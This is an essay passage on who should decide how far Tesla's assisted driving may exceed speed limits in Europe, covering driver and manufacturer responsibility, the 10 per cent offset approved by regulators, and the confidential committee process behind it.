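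Being responsible for a choice gives a person some claim to make it if that person also suffers when it goes wrong. A driver alone on a closed track bears the risk herself. On a public street, she may lose her licence or go to prison if she injures a cyclist, but her punishment doesn't undo his injury. The ethical knob in the previous debate about emergencies has the same problem because it makes the passenger responsible without giving the pedestrian a say.

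The best defence of the offset is that, as Traficom points out, drivers can already exceed the limit in any car, including with ordinary cruise control. A government that bans the offset but allows cruise control at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone seems to treat drivers of assisted cars more strictly than everyone else, even if their cars are safer.

This argument has some merit, but being able to break a rule doesn't give anyone the authority to do so. The methods of speeding also differ in how much the driver has to do. With the accelerator, she has to keep pressing while she watches the road. With ordinary cruise control, she picks one speed and has to change it when the limit changes. With the offset, she chooses once, and the car calculates how fast to go on each new street. Regulators can decide which of these features manufacturers build, even though they can't monitor how every driver uses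 the accelerator.

The driver also needs a way to exceed the limit in an emergency, such as a passenger's heart attack. She can already do this with the accelerator. That leaves the decision to her, and she knows why she is hurrying and can slow down when the reason no longer applies.

Officials can also hold a driver responsible for a speed she didn't choose, such as one the software picked under Contextual Max Speed. In the Belgian test, the car displayed a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, so a driver who trusted the screen would have believed she was obeying the law. She should have read the signs, but the company that built the misleading display deserves part of the blame.

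Taking over is also difficult. Traficom notes that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first move them to it, while the system may be turning it, and that the system sometimes reacts faster than a human can. She therefore has to anticipate its mistakes. It is reasonable to blame her for ignoring a warning or choosing a high offset, but less reasonable to blame her alone for a sudden error that nobody could have corrected in time.

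Tesla put the speed offset in the car, set the original maximum at 50 per cent and decided how the screen would present it. The driver is responsible for using the control, but the company is still responsible for offering it, and a regulator for approving it.

### A range negotiated by governments

Since November, several parties have influenced the speed of an assisted Tesla. A local authority sets the limit on a street, the approved software allows up to 10 per cent more, and the driver chooses how much of that margin to use. The research systems that learn a passenger's style also have preset bounds, but a public authority had to approve Tesla's.

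The change is a clear improvement. It lowers the highest speed in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h. The setting also returns to zero, so a driver no longer speeds because of a choice she made months ago. She would have to choose to exceed the limit at the start of each trip.

The remaining 10 per cent is still hard to justify. A speed limit is a public decision about how much danger a saved minute is worth on a particular road. When a council lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h outside a school, it accepts longer journeys to protect people on foot. An offset lets each driver raise that limit for themselves. If most drivers use it, a 30 km/h limit works like a 33 km/h one, and a council that wants cars to keep to 30 has to post a limit of about 27.

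Letting drivers choose from a range of speeds below the limit would raise far fewer objections. A nervous driver could ask for 45 km/h in a 50 zone. Her trip would take slightly longer, but a collision would be less severe for everyone else. She might delay the people behind her, so the regulator could set a minimum on fast roads. If governments also want to allow cars to exceed the limit to keep traffic flowing, they should specify the kinds of road where this reduces danger, instead of giving drivers a percentage to use everywhere.

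Europe's process for choosing 10 per cent is also open to criticism. Germany negotiated the figure with Tesla, and the committee's discussions are confidential. Elected governments have more right to make this decision than a carmaker or a driver, but a cyclist can't judge whether they made it well without seeing their reasons. Since the choice between 10 per cent and 50 was itself rough, governments could publish even rough estimates of the time drivers would save and the injuries the extra speed would cause.

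The committee's decision will affect more than Teslas. About 6,500 cars in Finland could use the system in June, 0.24 per cent of the passenger cars on its roads. If the Commission authorises an exemption for new technology, it must then adapt the general rules to match. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same exemption.
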